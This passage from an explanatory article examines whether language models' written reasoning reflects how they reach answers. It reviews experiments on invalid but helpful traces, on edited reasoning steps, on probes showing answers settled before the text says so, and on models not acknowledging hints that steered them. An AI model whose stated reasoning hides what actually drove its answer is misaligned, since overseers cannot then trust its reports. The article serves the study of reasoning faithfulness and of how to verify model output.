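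But the proof doesn't show how the model found it, because Lean accepts any valid proof regardless of its origin. The model may have tracked the relevant quantities in its activations, written them down in its 16 million tokens of text, or made many guesses and discarded the failures. Heuristics can also contribute to exact work. For example, an unreliable guess about which multiplication method to adapt can still lead to a correct proof.

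The formula pⁿ for the probability of getting every step right doesn't apply to such a session either, because the model could abandon a failed attempt and start another. We also can't estimate a success rate from one success without knowing how many other sessions failed. To find out how the model succeeded, researchers would need to study its written reasoning and activations and test the effects of changing them.

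Readers should check which claims a computer has verified. The original paper's certified theorems include the running times. In the follow-up, *Thin matrix products up to D &lt;= N^0.172* (2026), the Lean proofs for part of the work cover the method's correctness but not its running time. They represent some of the algorithms only by the exact answers those algorithms must return. Someone who knew only that the result had Lean proofs might assume they covered the running time.

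### Do the written steps have to be right?

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether written steps need to be correct to help. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and next takes the cell with the lowest value of

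f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. Each line records a cell being added to or removed from the list, so a program can replay the lines to reconstruct the state of the search and find the first illegal step.

Some models trained on the correct steps, some on the steps for an unrelated maze, and some on the paths alone. Each had 500,000 examples.

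| Training text before the path | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Steps for another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

On a second type of maze, the models trained on another maze's steps got 89.1 percent of paths right, compared with 56.2 percent for those trained on correct steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions then raised the accuracy of the models trained on correct steps to 89.1 percent, but the share of their correct paths whose written steps were valid fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

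Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that a model's written steps don't necessarily mean what they appear to mean. They recommend outside verification where safety matters.

Irrelevant text might help a model because every extra token gives it another pass through its layers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares this explanation with the idea that the content of the steps helps, and favors the latter.

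A later experiment, by a team that included two of the maze researchers, also found that content matters. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial school maths problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that needed up to 23. All sums were modulo 23, and a program could check every step against the problem. These are the percentages of correct answers:

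| Training text before the answer | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First tenth of the sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Steps for another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Models trained on another problem's steps solved almost every problem of up to four operations, so they must have worked out those answers in their activations. On the longest problems, they did little better than a program that always answered 0, which would score about 15 percent. They also did slightly worse than models trained without steps, whereas in the mazes, training on irrelevant steps worked far better than training on none. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

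The scrambled steps failed every check but helped as much as correct ones. Scrambling changed only the order of the tokens, so the model could still use the names and numbers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written tokens can carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next even if their ordinary English meaning doesn't describe that computation. Text that helps the model can therefore mislead a reader.

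Even the models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones. Among their correct answers, 0.5 percent had invalid steps at 15 operations and 31.6 percent (750 answers) did at 23. In 352 of those 750, the program couldn't parse the text, which is partly a formatting problem. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity.

Such a mistake can be hard to spot. In one problem, a manatee has 18 organs of one kind and 21 of another, and the marsh also has 21 manatees. A step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of the second kind of organ still gets the right total. The checking program doesn't check whether a step should add or multiply, so it can pass a set of steps that ends in a wrong answer.

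### Does the answer depend on what the model wrote?

Researchers can change the reasoning of a model already trained on ordinary text and see whether its answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the error should often carry through to the answer.

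In Gemma 2 9B, it carried through in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 percent on MMLU (an exam in many school and university subjects) and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on these tests was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, respectively, so the text had more effect on tests that were harder for the model.

The type of alteration doesn't explain this pattern. Jia and Mu had altered numbers or operations in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two. When they inserted false statements in GSM8K, only 6.5 percent carried through, while altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems carried through 64.5 percent of the time.

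The model could usually solve easy problems without relying on the altered step, but on hard ones it often built on what it had written. That can be a sign of state tracking, since a model that applies the rules correctly to a wrong state will get a wrong answer. But some of the inserted statements stated a wrong final answer, and a model that repeated one may only have been copying.

Much larger reasoning models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text so far whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

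On questions from MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the text lagged behind the probes much less. On a measure where 0 means that the text and the probes improve together, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text still lagged on the harder questions. Even so, backtracking and statements of realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift.

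MMLU and GPQA mostly test knowledge, but Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) included logic puzzles and competition maths. They made three open reasoning models give an answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Usually a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent.

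For competition maths, the researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when the changes came before the decisive point, and in 95 percent when they came after it. When testing the early text, the researchers also removed all the later text, so the model had no unaltered steps to help it recover.

Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. That may be too strong, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged but could have changed it if there had been a mistake.

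A model's explanation of its answer can also leave out what influenced that answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning to steer them away from an item they would normally include in their answers. In the Qwen models, the share of answers with that item fell from over 99 percent to below 15 percent. According to the title, the models didn't acknowledge the influence.

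One reply to such findings is that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, a view that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to two works from 2025. The results on difficulty fit this view and suggest that written reasoning is most informative on long formal problems, which a model can't solve in a single pass. But a wrong line is also most likely to lead to a wrong answer on those problems.

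*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes that some commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. In the maze experiments of *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the length of the reasoning depended on how much a maze differed from the training mazes and didn't reliably reflect how hard the maze was.

### Testing a model before relying on it

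If a user can write the transition rule as a short program, running that program is better than testing a model. When that isn't practical every time, the user can work out the right answers for a sample of cases and check how the model does on those where familiar cues don't help.

Suppose a company has three servers: one live, one on standby and one for archives. A log records each time two servers swap roles. A model that has to say which server is live at the end is solving the three-box problem with more meaningful names.

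The company could first replace "live", "standby" and "archive" with neutral labels, spell out anything the old names implied, and give the model the same logs again. If accuracy falls, the names were helping. But as with the boxes, a model that only counts exchanges would still pass this test.

Next, the company could reassign the words, for instance by using "live" for the spare server and "standby" for the one in use. If most errors match the words' ordinary meanings, the model may be unsafe on any task where the company uses a common word in an unusual sense.

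The test logs should also be longer than any the company expects to use. To get all of a 50-step log right 99 percent of the time, a model needs a success rate per step of

p = 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.9998

A test of single exchanges would need thousands of questions to detect a shortfall from that rate, while long logs reveal it sooner.

Finally, the company could cut a log short and ask the model for the roles of all three servers at that point, using a new conversation for each cut. The answers after ten and eleven exchanges should differ by exactly the eleventh exchange. If they don't, at least one is wrong, and the company can tell this without knowing the right answer. Writing out the state may also improve the model's performance, so the company should ask for it in normal use too.

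Another useful test is to ask about something other than the final result. The training problems used by Puduppully and colleagues always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in 20-operation problems, the model trained on correct steps was still right 87 percent of the time. But in problems with many irrelevant facts, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary calculations from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Most of these calculations led towards the last quantity, which suggests that the model's apparent ability to choose relevant steps was partly a tendency to calculate towards the end of the chain.

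A clean run of tests limits the likely failure rate but doesn't bring it to zero. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

q ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 60 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5 percent. After 300 tests without a failure, it could be as high as 1 percent. These limits apply only to problems like the ones tested. The model in the maths experiment was right 98.8 percent of the time on problems with 15 operations, but 58 percent of the time on problems with 23.

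When an answer matters and no program can read the original problem, a person can check the model's written states line by line. If the first line gives the correct starting state and each later line follows from the previous one by the rules, the final state is correct, whether or not the lines describe what happened inside the model.
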